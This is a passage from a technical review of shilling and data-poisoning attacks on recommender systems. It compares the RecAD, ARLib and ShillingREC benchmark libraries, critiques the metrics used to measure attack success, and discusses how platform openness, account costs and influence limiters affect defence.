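ARLib comes from a different team, whose first author is also called Wang. It has four modules, for data, recommenders, attacks and evaluation, and its main strength is the number of methods it includes. In November 2025, Ma, Wang and Li's README for *ARLib* listed ten recommenders and 14 attacks. The ARLib paper reports 15 attacks, which matches the README only if NoneAttack, a baseline that does nothing, counts as one.

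Half of the recommenders, including SGL and SimGCL, use self-supervised learning, and the attacks include one designed to target this type of model. RecAD's three victim models (MF, NCF and LightGCN) don't use self-supervised learning, so they can't show how well such an attack works on its intended target.

To run an experiment, a researcher edits two configuration files, one for the attack and one for the recommender, and starts the main program. Anyone who adds an attack must set two switches, which record whether it needs information about the recommender model and whether it needs the model's gradients, which measure how small changes would affect its loss. Readers of the code can see from these switches what the attack requires from the recommender, often more clearly than from the label "grey-box".

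The README lists no detectors or robust training methods, but ARLib can add generated fake profiles to a training dataset. Researchers can use the resulting dataset to test their own defences.

In the ARLib paper, Wang and colleagues contrast their library with RecAD, which they call "ADRec" and describe as concentrating on detection and offering only six attacks, all published before 2021. They are right that ARLib has far more attacks, but wrong about the number and dates of RecAD's. RecAD's README lists seven attacks, including Leg-UP, from 2022, and the RecAD paper tests eight.

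### ShillingREC and its two tracks

Cheng and colleagues designed ShillingREC to keep rating data and implicit feedback apart. An attack produces fake ratings for rating data and plain user-item pairs for implicit feedback. The design pairs rating attacks with rating prediction or with rankings from pointwise training, and implicit attacks with rankings from pairwise training.

The researcher sets up a ShillingREC experiment in YAML files, which are plain-text lists of settings. A top-level file names the dataset, attack and recommender, and ShillingREC loads the detailed settings for each. It also logs the settings, data size and results of every run.

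ShillingREC also stores the attacked datasets, filed by the settings that produced them. This saves computing time and makes comparisons fairer. The random attack picks new filler items each time it runs, so if a researcher generated fresh profiles for MF and for LightGCN, some of the difference between their results might come from the choice of fillers. A stored dataset gives both models the same fake accounts.

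The paper describes ShillingREC as a library for attacks and defences, but its model module contains only attacks and recommenders. SGL is the closest thing to a defence in the experiments, because its training may make it less sensitive to fake profiles.

The table compares the three libraries. In the last column, MAE is the mean absolute error and RMSE is the root mean squared error. Both measure how far predicted ratings are from the real ones.

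| | RecAD | ARLib | ShillingREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Explicit or implicit | Implicit | Separate tracks for explicit and implicit |
| Datasets | 11 in the README, including MovieLens-1M, Yelp and Amazon games | Supplied as a separate download | MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and CiaoDVD in the experiments |
| Victim models | MF, NCF, LightGCN | 10, half of them self-supervised | MF, NeuMF, LightGCN, SGL |
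| Attacks | 7 in the README, 8 in the paper | 14 | 6 in the experiments |
| Defences | 6 detectors in the paper | None listed | None in the model module |
| Measures | HR@K for attacks; precision, recall and F1 for detectors | Measures of attack strength and model robustness | MAE and RMSE for ratings; HR@K and NDCG@K for rankings |
| Latest dated sign of maintenance | 2023 paper; one packaged release | README cites a 2024 survey, so an edit in 2024 or later | 2024 release |

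RecAD is the only one of the three with detectors, while ARLib has the widest choice of attacks and victim models. ShillingREC best suits someone who wants to measure errors in predicted ratings.

A library can make papers comparable only if researchers use it, and none of these libraries had become a common standard by April 2024, when Cheng and colleagues counted each project's GitHub stars. RecAD had 21 and ARLib had 74, compared with 3,200 for RecBole. Stars are a crude measure of use, and specialised tools attract fewer people than general ones.

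### The dispute over converting attacks

Cheng and colleagues justified a third library by criticising the other two. They wrote that RecAD mainly targets rating data and is not adapted to implicit feedback. ARLib handles implicit feedback, but it converts attacks designed for ratings, and they considered this conversion potentially unfair to those attacks.

The first criticism is wrong about RecAD's victim models. The sample code in the RecAD paper loads Yelp as implicit data, and the README does the same with MovieLens-1M. The README also shows training batches of a user, a positive item and a negative item, the format for pairwise training.

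The criticism fits RecAD's attacks better. In the README scripts, the attacker, AUSH, works with star ratings, while the victim, LightGCN, learns from implicit feedback. Cheng and colleagues classify AUSH as a rating attack, so RecAD has to convert the fake ratings into plain interactions before LightGCN can use them, which its data module has an option to do. RecAD therefore supports implicit feedback, but in this example it relies on the same kind of conversion that Cheng and colleagues object to in ARLib.

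How much of an attack is lost in conversion depends on the attack and the conversion rule. The table below applies the two common rules to the five invented profiles used earlier to illustrate the standard attacks. The second rule uses a threshold of four stars.

| Attack | Every rating becomes a 1 | Only four and five stars become a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | X, Y, Z, target | X, Z, target |
| Average | X, Y, Z, target | Y, target |
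| Bandwagon | Popular film, X, Z, target | Popular film, Z, target |
| Segment | Same genre 1 and 2, X, target | Same genre 1 and 2, target |
| Love/hate | X, Y, Z, target | Target |

Under the first rule, the random, average and love/hate profiles become identical, so the extra knowledge of the ratings that the average attack requires gives it no advantage. The second rule weakens the love/hate attack even more, because it removes all the filler films and leaves the account with only the target. In the five-film example, an account like that had no effect on Ana's recommendations.

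The segment attack loses much less. The second rule removes the film given a low rating and keeps the two from the target's genre, which leaves a sensible profile for a click-based service. The bandwagon attack also keeps its popular film under both rules. Both attacks depend largely on the choice of items, which is preserved when the ratings are lost.

ARLib includes the random and bandwagon attacks but omits the average and love/hate attacks, whose profiles depend most on the ratings. The conversion problem remains for more complex methods such as AUSH and Leg-UP, which Cheng and colleagues also class as rating attacks.

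Three of ARLib's 14 attacks come from papers on federated recommenders, which train partly on users' own devices. ARLib is built for attacks that produce poisoned data, and its ten recommenders are ordinary centralised models, so these three attacks also appear to run under conditions they weren't designed for.

ShillingREC has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues ran four attacks on the implicit track, but only RevAdv was designed for implicit feedback. They classify the other three (random, bandwagon and AUSH) as rating attacks, and their account of the experiment doesn't include the rule they used to convert them. They could have tested rating attacks on rankings without conversion in the explicit track, but their experiments there cover only rating prediction.

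Converting ratings to clicks is reasonable when testing how well a click-based service would withstand an attack. Such a service doesn't collect ratings, so an attack that depends on them should score low. That score isn't evidence that the attack would fail on a rating site, which it was designed for. A fair comparison of methods would specify the conversion rule and, where possible, test each rating attack on a recommender that uses ratings.

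### Choices left to the user

Two researchers can install the same library and still run very different tests, most obviously by choosing different numbers of fake accounts. SDLib's example settings add fake accounts equal to 1% of the genuine users, while Cheng and colleagues used 20% in ShillingREC. On the full MovieLens-1M dataset, that means 60 accounts or about 1,200. RecAD also lets the user set the number of filler items, and a result means little unless it is reported with both the number of fake accounts and the number of filler items.

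Target items can differ just as much. On the explicit track, Cheng and colleagues promoted popular items and used one target for every three fake accounts. For the full MovieLens-1M, that is about 400 films, more than a tenth of the catalogue. On the implicit track, they chose targets at random and used one for every 200 fake accounts, or about six films. A film that already appears in many recommendation lists has less room to rise than an obscure one, and an attacker who promotes 400 films at once has to divide the effort between them. Researchers who compare two attacks should therefore use the same list of targets for both, and publish it.

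Chance can also affect a RecAD experiment by determining which 20% of users the attacker sees, which filler items it picks and what values the models' vectors start from. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and runs with the same seed make the same random choices. The example scripts in the README don't set a seed.

Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but the result may still be due to luck. Wang and colleagues found Leg-UP's performance unstable and suggested that it depends heavily on how training starts. Yet their table of attack results gives a single value for each test, with no indication of variation. Running each attack with several different seeds would show whether the gap between two attacks is larger than the variation from chance.

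The last choice is how carefully to train the victim. RecAD supplies default settings that users can change, such as vector length and the number of LightGCN layers. Each model also has its own training procedure, because Wang and colleagues wanted to make new models easy to add. The README scripts train the victim for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. If that is enough for MF but not for LightGCN, the experiment compares a fully trained model with an undertrained one, and the difference in results may have little to do with how well either resists attack. Reporting the victim's accuracy on clean data next to the attack results would help readers spot this.

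Researchers also have to decide whether to tune the victim model again after the attack. Keeping the settings they chose on clean data is better for comparing attacks, because any change in the recommendations then comes from the fake profiles and the randomness of training. Tuning again gives a more realistic picture of the damage, since a real platform would probably tune its model on whatever data it had, including the fake profiles.

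## How attack success is measured and what the comparisons found

An attack can raise the score a recommender gives the target item without putting the item in anyone's recommendation list. It can also put the target in many lists without making the other recommendations noticeably worse. Two researchers using the same data and fake profiles can therefore disagree about whether an attack succeeded if they measure different things.

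### Prediction shift

Prediction shift is the average change in the target item's predicted rating. Cheng and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PS}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat r'_{ut}-\hat r_{ut}\right)$$

where $\hat r_{ut}$ is the rating the model predicts for user $u$ and target $t$ before the attack, and $\hat r'_{ut}$ is its prediction afterwards. A successful push attack has a positive shift and a successful nuke attack a negative one. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the measure as an absolute change. If that means dropping the sign, a push attack that backfires can score as well as one that works.

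A higher predicted rating doesn't guarantee a recommendation. Suppose a film needs a predicted rating of 4.4 stars to enter a user's top ten. An attack that raises its prediction by a full star, from 2.5 to 3.5, still leaves it off the list, while a film that starts at 4.3 would need an increase of only 0.1 stars to get on.

Prediction shift also works poorly for models that don't predict ratings. BPR training depends only on the differences between a user's scores, so adding 1 to every score changes no recommendation but produces a prediction shift of 1.

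### The target's hit ratio

For recommendation lists, the usual measure is the change in the target's HR@K. Researchers can report it as a difference or a ratio, which can give very different impressions. In the RecAD experiments by Wang and colleagues, the AIA attack raised HR@50 on MovieLens-1M from 0.0297 to 0.0459, an increase of 1.6 percentage points, or 55%. On Amazon games, AUSH raised it more than a thousandfold, from 0.0003 to 0.4392, largely because the targets appeared in almost no users' lists before the attack. The ratio is undefined when the clean value is zero.

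The score also depends on which users are counted. A recommender normally leaves out items a user has already watched, so if 40% of users have watched the target, HR@K over all users can't exceed 0.6. Yang and colleagues avoid this ceiling by counting only users who haven't interacted with the target. Nguyen and colleagues measure success on a held-out group of genuine users whom the attacker can't identify, so the attacker can't tune the profiles to them.

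For attacks meant to reach one group and leave others alone, Xie and colleagues subtract the target item's hit ratio among other users from its hit ratio in the intended group. An attack that reaches 6% of the intended group and 2% of everyone else scores 0.04. An attack that reaches 50% and 46% gets the same score, though it is hardly selective, so the difference is only informative alongside the two hit ratios.

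None of these measures covers the damage to other recommendations. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025) therefore reports the target's HR and NDCG separately from the relative change in the recommender's overall HR and NDCG. A large fall in overall accuracy may be a drawback for a push attack because it could alert the platform. In their survey, the ARLib team (Wang and colleagues) give the example of PipAttack, which tries to promote its target in federated recommenders while affecting overall performance as little as possible.

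### Rank improvement

Rank improvement (RI) measures how much of an attack's effect a defence removes. Cheng and colleagues credit it to Chenwang Wu and co-authors, who proposed it in 2021. Despite the name, it uses hit ratios and not ranks:

$$\text{RI}=1-\frac{\text{HR}_{\text{defence}}-\text{HR}_{\text{origin}}}{\text{HR}_{\text{attack}}-\text{HR}_{\text{origin}}}$$

Here $\text{HR}_{\text{origin}}$ is the target's hit ratio on clean data, $\text{HR}_{\text{attack}}$ is its hit ratio after an attack with no defence, and $\text{HR}_{\text{defence}}$ is its hit ratio after the attack with the defence. An RI of 1 means the defence restored the target's original hit ratio, and an RI of 0 means it had no effect.

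The AIA result on MovieLens-1M gives a clean value of 0.0297 and an attacked value of 0.0459. Suppose a defence brings the hit ratio down to 0.0350. Then

$$\text{RI}=1-\frac{0.0350-0.0297}{0.0459-0.0297}=1-\frac{0.0053}{0.0162}\approx 0.67$$

so the defence has removed about two thirds of the attack's effect.

The formula is meant for attacks that worked. RecAD's random attack lowered the target's HR@50 from 0.0297 to 0.0228, which makes the denominator negative. The table compares the RI for both attacks at three invented values of $\text{HR}_{\text{defence}}$.

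| Target's HR@50 with a defence | RI against AIA | RI against the random attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 1.60 | −0.41 |
| 0.0297 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0350 | 0.67 | 1.77 |

Against the random attack, the best-scoring defence leaves the target more visible than it was before the attack, and the defence that keeps the target least visible gets a negative score.

RI is also unstable when an attack has little effect. Leg-UP changed HR@50 on MovieLens-1M by only 0.0014, or about eight of the 5,950 users. If a defence moved the hit ratio by the same amount, the RI would change by a full point. Readers need the three hit ratios as well as the RI to notice either problem.

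### RecAD's comparison of attacks

Wang and colleagues used RecAD to compare eight attacks on three datasets. The table shows part of their results for MovieLens-1M and Yelp.

| Attack | Data available to the attacker | MovieLens-1M HR@10 | MovieLens-1M HR@50 | Yelp HR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0050 | 0.0297 | 0.0375 |
| Random | All | 0.0050 | 0.0228 | 0.0214 |
| Segment | All | 0.0069 | 0.0288 | 0.0153 |
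| Bandwagon | All | 0.0059 | 0.0267 | 0.0257 |
| Average | All | 0.0016 | 0.0167 | 0.0169 |
| WGAN | All | 0.0023 | 0.0149 | 0.0254 |
| AIA | 20% | 0.0078 | 0.0459 | 0.0465 |
| AUSH | 20% | 0.0071 | 0.0434 | 0.0393 |
| Leg-UP | 20% | 0.0094 | 0.0283 | 0.0162 |

Only AIA and AUSH raised HR@50 on these datasets. The other six attacks left their own targets in fewer lists than before.

How the attacks rank depends on the length of the recommendation list. On MovieLens-1M, Leg-UP had the highest HR@10, but its HR@50 was lower than with no attack. It brought the target item into the top ten for some users, but the share of users with the target between ranks 11 and 50 fell from 2.47% to 1.89%. An attacker would choose Leg-UP for a home page with ten films and AIA for a long list.

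Wang and colleagues report that the random attack was the worst on every dataset and measure, but their results support this only on Amazon games, not on MovieLens-1M. Its hit ratio on Amazon games was zero at every list length. On MovieLens-1M, the average attack and WGAN had lower hit ratios than the random attack at all four list lengths they tested.

They suggest that the random attack may have backfired because its profiles were random. One possible mechanism is that the recommender has to fit a single vector for the target to both its genuine audience and the fake accounts. Accounts with randomly chosen filler items have no consistent taste, so training on them may pull the target's vector away from the people who would otherwise have liked it.

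Chance is another possible explanation. All eight attacks are compared with the same run without an attack, and if the target happened to do unusually well in that run, every attack would look less effective than it was. The random attack's loss of 0.69 percentage points on MovieLens-1M corresponds to about 41 users. An unusually high baseline wouldn't change the order of the attacks, though, and AIA and AUSH would still rank highest at HR@50.

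The gap between the random and average attacks may also be partly noise. If RecAD turned every fake rating into a 1 before training the victim, the two methods would be identical, and the difference between 0.0228 and 0.0167 would be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't specify the conversion rule for this experiment.

### More data for the attacker

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of the data available to AIA and Leg-UP. Both attacks generally did better with more data, although AIA's performance dipped slightly at 50%. A comparison between attacks given different amounts of data therefore reflects their access to data as well as the quality of their methods.

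In the main comparison, AIA and AUSH had data from only 20% of users and still beat attacks that had data from all users, which makes their success more impressive. But more data doesn't help every method equally. The random attack needs only overall rating statistics, so data from the other 80% of users would add very little.

### The missing victim and budget

Wang and colleagues don't state which recommender they attacked in this comparison or how many fake accounts they used. LightGCN is a reasonable guess because the example scripts in their README attack it, but nothing links the scripts to the published results. The scripts don't set the number of fake accounts either, so they use the default in the code.

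Without knowing the budget, readers can't tell whether AIA's 1.6-point gain took 60 accounts or 600. The table can still suggest which attacks did better under one set of conditions, if they all had the same budget, but it can't show how much damage an attacker with a given number of accounts could do.

The victim model can matter just as much as the budget, as the ShillingREC experiments show.

### The same attacks on four recommenders

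Cheng and colleagues used ShillingREC to run four attacks on MF, NeuMF, LightGCN and SGL with implicit feedback. They trained these models with pairwise comparisons.

Their budget allowed fake accounts equal to 20% of the genuine users, which is 20 times the budget Xie and colleagues tested and 400 times the lowest that Mao and colleagues tested. On the full MovieLens-1M dataset, it would add about 200,000 fake interactions. If every fake account clicked on every target film, each target would gain about 1,200 viewers, while the average film has 270.

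These are the target items' HR@50 values on MovieLens-1M:

| Attack | MF | NeuMF | LightGCN | SGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0076 | 0.0156 | 0.0158 | 0.0173 |
| Random | 0.0071 | 0.0365 | 0.0145 | 0.0109 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0020 | 0.0264 | 0.0108 | 0.0128 |
| AUSH | 0.4456 | 0.0577 | 0.0129 | 0.0180 |
| RevAdv | 0.0062 | 0.0272 | 0.0242 | 0.0286 |

With the same budget, the AUSH attack raised HR@50 to 0.4456 on MF but lowered it to 0.0129 on LightGCN. Testing only one of these models would therefore give a misleading picture of how effective the attack is.

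RevAdv was the most effective attack on LightGCN and SGL, but it slightly lowered the target's hit ratio on MF. This is surprising because RevAdv normally tunes its profiles on a form of matrix factorisation. Its usual surrogate learns pointwise, while this MF model learned pairwise, but that difference can't fully explain the result because RevAdv raised HR@50 on MF from 0.0011 to 0.4329 on the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset.

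Cheng and colleagues conclude that AUSH and RevAdv are more effective than heuristic attacks. Most of their results support this, but on MovieLens-1M the random attack beat RevAdv on both MF and NeuMF.

The random attack also lowered the target's HR@50 on MF, LightGCN and SGL, but raised it from 0.0156 to 0.0365 on NeuMF. The three decreases give some independent support to RecAD's finding that random profiles can hurt their own target, even with a very large budget.

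A model's apparent robustness can depend on the list length. After the AUSH attack on MovieLens-100K, LightGCN had a target HR@10 of 0.0034, compared with 0.0113 for SGL. At HR@50, the figures were 0.5096 for LightGCN and 0.0541 for SGL. The attack had put the target in the top fifty for about half of LightGCN's users, but rarely in their top ten.

### A hit ratio that jumps from 0 to 99%

The strangest result came from the random attack on NeuMF using CiaoDVD, a set of DVD ratings. After the attack, the target item appeared in no user's top ten (HR@10 of 0) but in almost every user's top fifty (HR@50 of 0.9892).

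All the hit ratios for CiaoDVD are multiples of 1/462, which suggests that the test covered 462 users, 457 of whom had the target in their top fifty. Fake accounts equal to 20% of 462 users would number about 92. Cheng and colleagues used one target for every 200 fake accounts, so they presumably had only one here. The NDCG values help to show where it ranked in users' lists.

With a single target, each user who has it at rank $r$ contributes $1/\log_2(r+1)$ to NDCG, and users without it contribute nothing. NDCG@50 was 0.1823, so the average contribution per hit was

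$$\frac{0.1823}{0.9892}\approx 0.184$$

which corresponds to a rank of about 42. The ranks can't have varied much around the lower part of the list, because the smallest possible contribution, at rank 50, is 0.176. Even if some users had the target at rank 11 and all the others had it at rank 50, the first group could have made up only about 8% of the hits.

NeuMF ranked the DVD in nearly the same low position for almost everyone, which suggests it was giving all users much the same list. A personalised recommender would normally rank the same DVD high for some people and low for others.

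The other attacks on this model produced similar jumps. AUSH also put the target in 457 users' top fifty and nobody's top ten, with an average contribution equivalent to rank 36. The bandwagon attack put the target in 445 users' top ten, mostly in first or second place.

The shared list may have been a popularity ranking. The 92 fake accounts would have made the target more popular, perhaps enough to lift it to 42nd place. But this doesn't explain the bandwagon result, because that attack gives the target no more clicks than the random attack and adds clicks to already popular items. Cheng and colleagues measured only the target's position in these tests, so their results don't show whether NeuMF made useful recommendations on CiaoDVD even before the attack.

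When everyone gets nearly the same list, the hit ratio is close to 0 if the target ranks just below the cutoff and close to 1 if it ranks just above. The 462 users then provide little more evidence than one user would, and an HR@50 of 0.9892 mainly shows that the target moved into the top 50 of what is nearly a single list. Counting the distinct items recommended across all users would have revealed that the lists were so similar.

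### Whether SGL resists attacks better

Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is more robust than the other models and suggest that its self-supervised training filters out abnormal data. Their results for the random and bandwagon attacks mostly support the conclusion about robustness. On CiaoDVD, for example, neither attack put the target in any SGL user's top ten, while the bandwagon attack put it in the top ten for 6% of LightGCN's users. SGL also withstood AUSH well on MovieLens-1M, where HR@10 fell from 0.0012 to 0.0008.

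The results for RevAdv are different:

| Victim | MovieLens-1M HR@10 | CiaoDVD HR@10 | CiaoDVD HR@50 | CiaoDVD NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | 0.0005 | 0.0303 | 0.1126 | 0.0155 |
| NeuMF | 0.0044 | 0.6320 | 0.7381 | 0.2749 |
| LightGCN | 0.0020 | 0.4004 | 0.6905 | 0.1421 |
| SGL | 0.0045 | 0.3420 | 0.4134 | 0.2798 |

On MovieLens-1M, SGL had the highest hit ratio of the four after the attack. It rose from its clean value by almost the same amount as NeuMF's and nearly five times as much as LightGCN's. On CiaoDVD, the attack reached 34% of SGL's users but only 3% of MF's.

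On CiaoDVD, SGL resisted the attack better than LightGCN by hit ratio but worse by NDCG@10. The target item reached fewer of SGL's users, but it usually ranked first or second when it did. On LightGCN, the average NDCG contribution per hit corresponds to about sixth place. By NDCG@10, SGL was the most affected of the four models, though only slightly more than NeuMF.

These results use only one target for CiaoDVD and about six for MovieLens-1M, so different targets could change the order. They are still enough to reject a general claim that SGL is more robust. The data better support a narrower claim that SGL resisted profiles built from random or popular items well, but was vulnerable to profiles optimised to promote the target. Its designers meant it to handle accidental noise, which random fake profiles resemble more closely than optimised ones.

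*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) goes further and argues that contrastive learning, the type of self-supervised training SGL uses, can make it easier for attackers to promote items. This training spreads the vectors more evenly through the available space, which the paper identifies as the main reason attackers can promote items.

The paper also introduces CLeaR, an attack that exploits this effect. It uses fake profiles that spread the vectors out even more evenly and raise the target in users' lists. An attack designed for one type of model is a harder test than any of the four attacks in the ShillingREC experiments.

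ARLib would be a good place to settle the question because Ma and colleagues include both CLeaR and self-supervised recommenders in it. In the survey that introduced the library, Wang and colleagues report comparing 15 attacks. They refer readers to a separate findings file in the code repository for the results, so the survey has no numbers to compare with those from RecAD and ShillingREC.

### Why rating error does not measure promotion

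For explicit feedback, Cheng and colleagues used MAE and RMSE to measure the average error of all predicted ratings. In their test on MovieLens-1M, the AUSH attack increased NeuMF's MAE from 0.6907 to 0.7058. Predictions became slightly worse overall, but the increase doesn't show whether the attack promoted its targets.

Averaging the error over all test ratings dilutes an attack's effect on its target. Suppose the test data contain 100,000 ratings, 27 of which are for the target film. If an attack raises the film's predicted rating by a full star for everyone, the MAE can rise by at most 27/100,000, or 0.00027, so even a very successful promotion would barely change it. Cheng and colleagues promoted many popular films at once, so their targets probably made up a larger share of the test ratings, but the overall error still doesn't separate the targets from the other films.

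A change in the error also doesn't show whether the attack raised or lowered the target's predicted ratings. If the model had predicted three stars for people who later gave the target film five, an attack that raised those predictions would both promote the film and reduce the error.

Researchers can calculate an error only where they have a real rating to compare with the prediction. An attacker mainly wants to reach people who haven't watched the film, and most of those people have no rating for it in the test data. Prediction shift doesn't need a real rating because it compares two predictions. Cheng and colleagues define the measure earlier in the paper but don't report it for these experiments.

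MAE and RMSE measure overall error, so they are better suited to untargeted attacks. They would capture only the general damage from an attack such as SGLD, which tries to change all of the recommender's predictions while also promoting a target, with weights that set the balance between the two goals.

On CiaoDVD, the random attack reduced the accuracy of NeuMF's ratings more than AUSH did, raising MAE from 0.7250 to 0.7803, compared with 0.7462 under AUSH. AUSH could still have been much better at promoting the target films.

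Cheng and colleagues also compared the four recommenders' rating errors after the AUSH attack. The table shows the MAE for each, with the clean values they published.

| Victim | MovieLens-1M, clean | MovieLens-1M, after AUSH | CiaoDVD, clean | CiaoDVD, after AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF | Not reported | 0.6936 | Not reported | 0.7972 |
| NeuMF | 0.6907 | 0.7058 | 0.7250 | 0.7462 |
| LightGCN | Not reported | 0.6914 | Not reported | 1.0394 |
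| SGL | Not reported | 0.7091 | Not reported | 1.0417 |

LightGCN's error on CiaoDVD is much higher than NeuMF's, but it may have been just as high before the attack. He and colleagues designed LightGCN to rank items, so it may be poor at predicting star ratings on a small dataset. SGL, which builds on LightGCN, has almost the same error. Only NeuMF has a clean result to compare against, so the attack's effect on the errors of MF, LightGCN and SGL is unknown.

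## Why open participation makes defence hard

In the ShillingREC experiments, the attacker had one fake account for every five genuine users. A real attacker would have to register or buy those accounts, and the difficulty of doing so depends on how open the platform is. Cheng and colleagues begin their survey by blaming openness for the vulnerability of recommenders. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) does the same and adds that the possible gains give attackers a reason to try. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

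1. Anyone can add data to the interaction matrix at little cost.
2. The data one account adds can change what other people see.
3. The platform records behaviour and can't observe what people really like.
4. The platform therefore can't remove a fake profile that behaves like a genuine one without also removing genuine profiles.

The conclusion is correct for any rule that uses only one row of the matrix at a time. The fake account in the film example watched A, B, C and E, but a genuine user could have watched the same four films. Any such rule that deletes the fake account's row would also delete the genuine user's.

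Platforms have more evidence than single rows, however. Even if sixty accounts each look ordinary, a sudden jump in film E's audience may look suspicious. Platforms may also use data from outside the matrix, such as payment details, devices and registration times. And the conclusion applies only to removing profiles. A platform that can't tell which profiles are fake may still be able to limit the harm they do.

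### Three kinds of openness

Openness can mean open registration, visible data or published methods, and a platform can restrict one of these without changing the others.

Open registration lets anyone create an account whose activity enters the training data. Without it, an attacker would have to take over existing accounts or pay their owners.

Visible data help the attacker decide what the fake accounts should do. Mao and colleagues point out that parts of Amazon's and Steam's data are public, and that Netflix released film ratings for a prize competition. Even if a service stops publishing datasets, it still has to show its recommendations to users.

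*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that relies on those recommendations. The attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the interaction data. If a site lists similar items beside each product, the attacker follows the lists from item to item and records them. If a site tailors recommendations to each user's history, the attacker gives new accounts random histories and records what the site recommends. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on these records to estimate which items the hidden recommender treats as similar.

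Zhang and colleagues collected samples from live websites but, for ethical reasons, ran the attacks only on datasets. They report that the attacks worked on nine recommendation algorithms and did better than white-box attacks that had access to the algorithm and the training data. The white-box attacks were probably weak, because an attacker with full knowledge could always ignore that knowledge and use Zhang and colleagues' method.

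Published methods are the third kind of openness. Zhang and colleagues say that services keep their exact algorithms secret and that the public knows only that many use collaborative filtering. This secrecy may give little protection, because recommenders typically apply a well-known algorithm, and an attacker can therefore easily anticipate how a rating will affect later predictions (Resnick and Sami, 2008, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*).

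### What an account costs

Platforms can make accounts more expensive. Mao and colleagues mention limits on how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and the money and labour needed to run many accounts. Their own attack uses fewer accounts, but they stress that an attacker would still bear the cost of registering them and have to get past checks for bots and fraud.

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) consider two stricter measures. A platform could ask every user for a credit card number, which might work in a shop. On a service such as YouTube, where most people don't pay for anything, it would intrude on privacy and drive users away. A platform could also learn only from purchases, which are more likely to be honest, but it would have to ignore page views, which are far more plentiful and can improve recommendations.

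Learning only from purchases would make an attack more expensive, mainly because the attacker would have to buy the filler items. Suppose an attacker has 500 accounts, each with one target item and 37 filler items, the profile length in Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens. If the recommender learns from clicks, the 19,000 interactions cost almost nothing once the accounts exist. If it learns only from purchases and every item costs $10, the fillers cost $185,000. The attacker also spends $5,000 on the target item, but gets that money back, less the platform's fee, if they are the seller.

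The rule therefore makes it expensive to build a convincing purchase history, but not to fake a sale. It does little to stop a seller who secretly refunds ordinary customers for buying and praising a product, because those customers already have purchase histories.

Attackers' willingness to pay also varies. *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost* (Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer, 2010) points out that sellers of unpopular and poor products have strong incentives to manipulate rankings. Some attackers can buy influence without creating any accounts. Resnick and Sami describe a side market around Digg, a site that recommended articles, where people could pay to have their articles rated highly. A phone check on new accounts wouldn't stop someone from selling votes from a real account.

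### Attacks on real services

Attackers don't always need fake accounts to manipulate live services. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) showed that third parties could exploit personalisation to make content of their choice more visible, without the user or the service knowing. They demonstrated these "pollution attacks" on three popular web services using cross-site request forgery, which works through a genuine user's browser.

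Checks on new accounts can't prevent this attack, because the polluted history belongs to a real person. But the attack is weak evidence that open participation makes defence hard, because it exploits a flaw in web security that a site can fix by rejecting forged requests, while still letting anyone register. The attacker also has to reach the browsers of the people whose histories they want to change, whereas a shilling attack can influence people who have no contact with the attacker.

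In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) studied recommenders that use co-visits, meaning visits by the same person to two items. These systems rely on the assumption that items people often visited together in the past will be visited together again. They use a graph with one point for each item to record how many views each item has and how often people visit pairs of items together. Yang, Gong and Cai think YouTube and Amazon probably use such systems.

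A recommender based on co-visits can be easy to manipulate because the attacker may need to compete with only a few items. Suppose a product page lists the three items with the most co-visits, and their counts are 40, 30 and 20. A target item with 2 co-visits needs 19 more to take third place, whether the site has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Real systems may adjust the counts for popularity, but the number of fake co-visits needed still depends on the product page the attacker chooses. Stating the size of an attack as a share of all users would therefore be misleading.

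According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2017 method finds the best use of a limited number of fake visits by solving a constrained linear optimisation problem. The main version needs the full co-visit graph, and a version for attackers with less knowledge works only on a simplified linear recommender. An attacker who can see only a site's public pages would therefore do worse than the main version suggests.

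Yan and Van Roy report that Amazon recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. They say that someone had manipulated the recommender, perhaps for reasons other than money.

In these cases, outsiders changed recommendations on real services. How often this happens is hard to estimate because, as Cheng and colleagues note, production data with known fake users are not readily available.

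### Making raters earn their influence

A platform can also limit how much one account's data changes what others see. The influence limiter that Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 gives new raters almost no influence and lets them earn more by improving predictions.

The limiter works separately for each person who receives recommendations, or for a group who all receive the same ones. Suppose that person is Ana. When another user rates a film, the system notes how much the rating changes its prediction for her. If Ana later rates the film herself, the system can check whether the change made its prediction more or less accurate. It then adjusts the other user's credit and limits that user's influence on the next film so that

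$$\text{largest possible harm}\;\le\;\text{net help so far}+\frac{c}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand, and $c$ is the total damage it will accept. Harm is an increase in prediction error, and help is a decrease. If $n$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 1, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001. Even if all 1,000 accounts use their allowances to mislead Ana, the total damage is at most 1.

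Resnick and Sami call a recommender $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with at most $n$ fake identities can't cause more than $c$ total immediate damage across all items. They prove that the limiter can meet this standard under mild technical assumptions about the attack. The proof requires no minimum number or share of honest raters, and the system doesn't have to identify fake accounts.

The order in which ratings arrive also matters. If ten fake accounts give a film the same accurate rating, the first may improve Ana's prediction, but the others have less error left to correct and so earn less credit. This makes it harder for an attacker to build a large group of trusted accounts by copying ratings.

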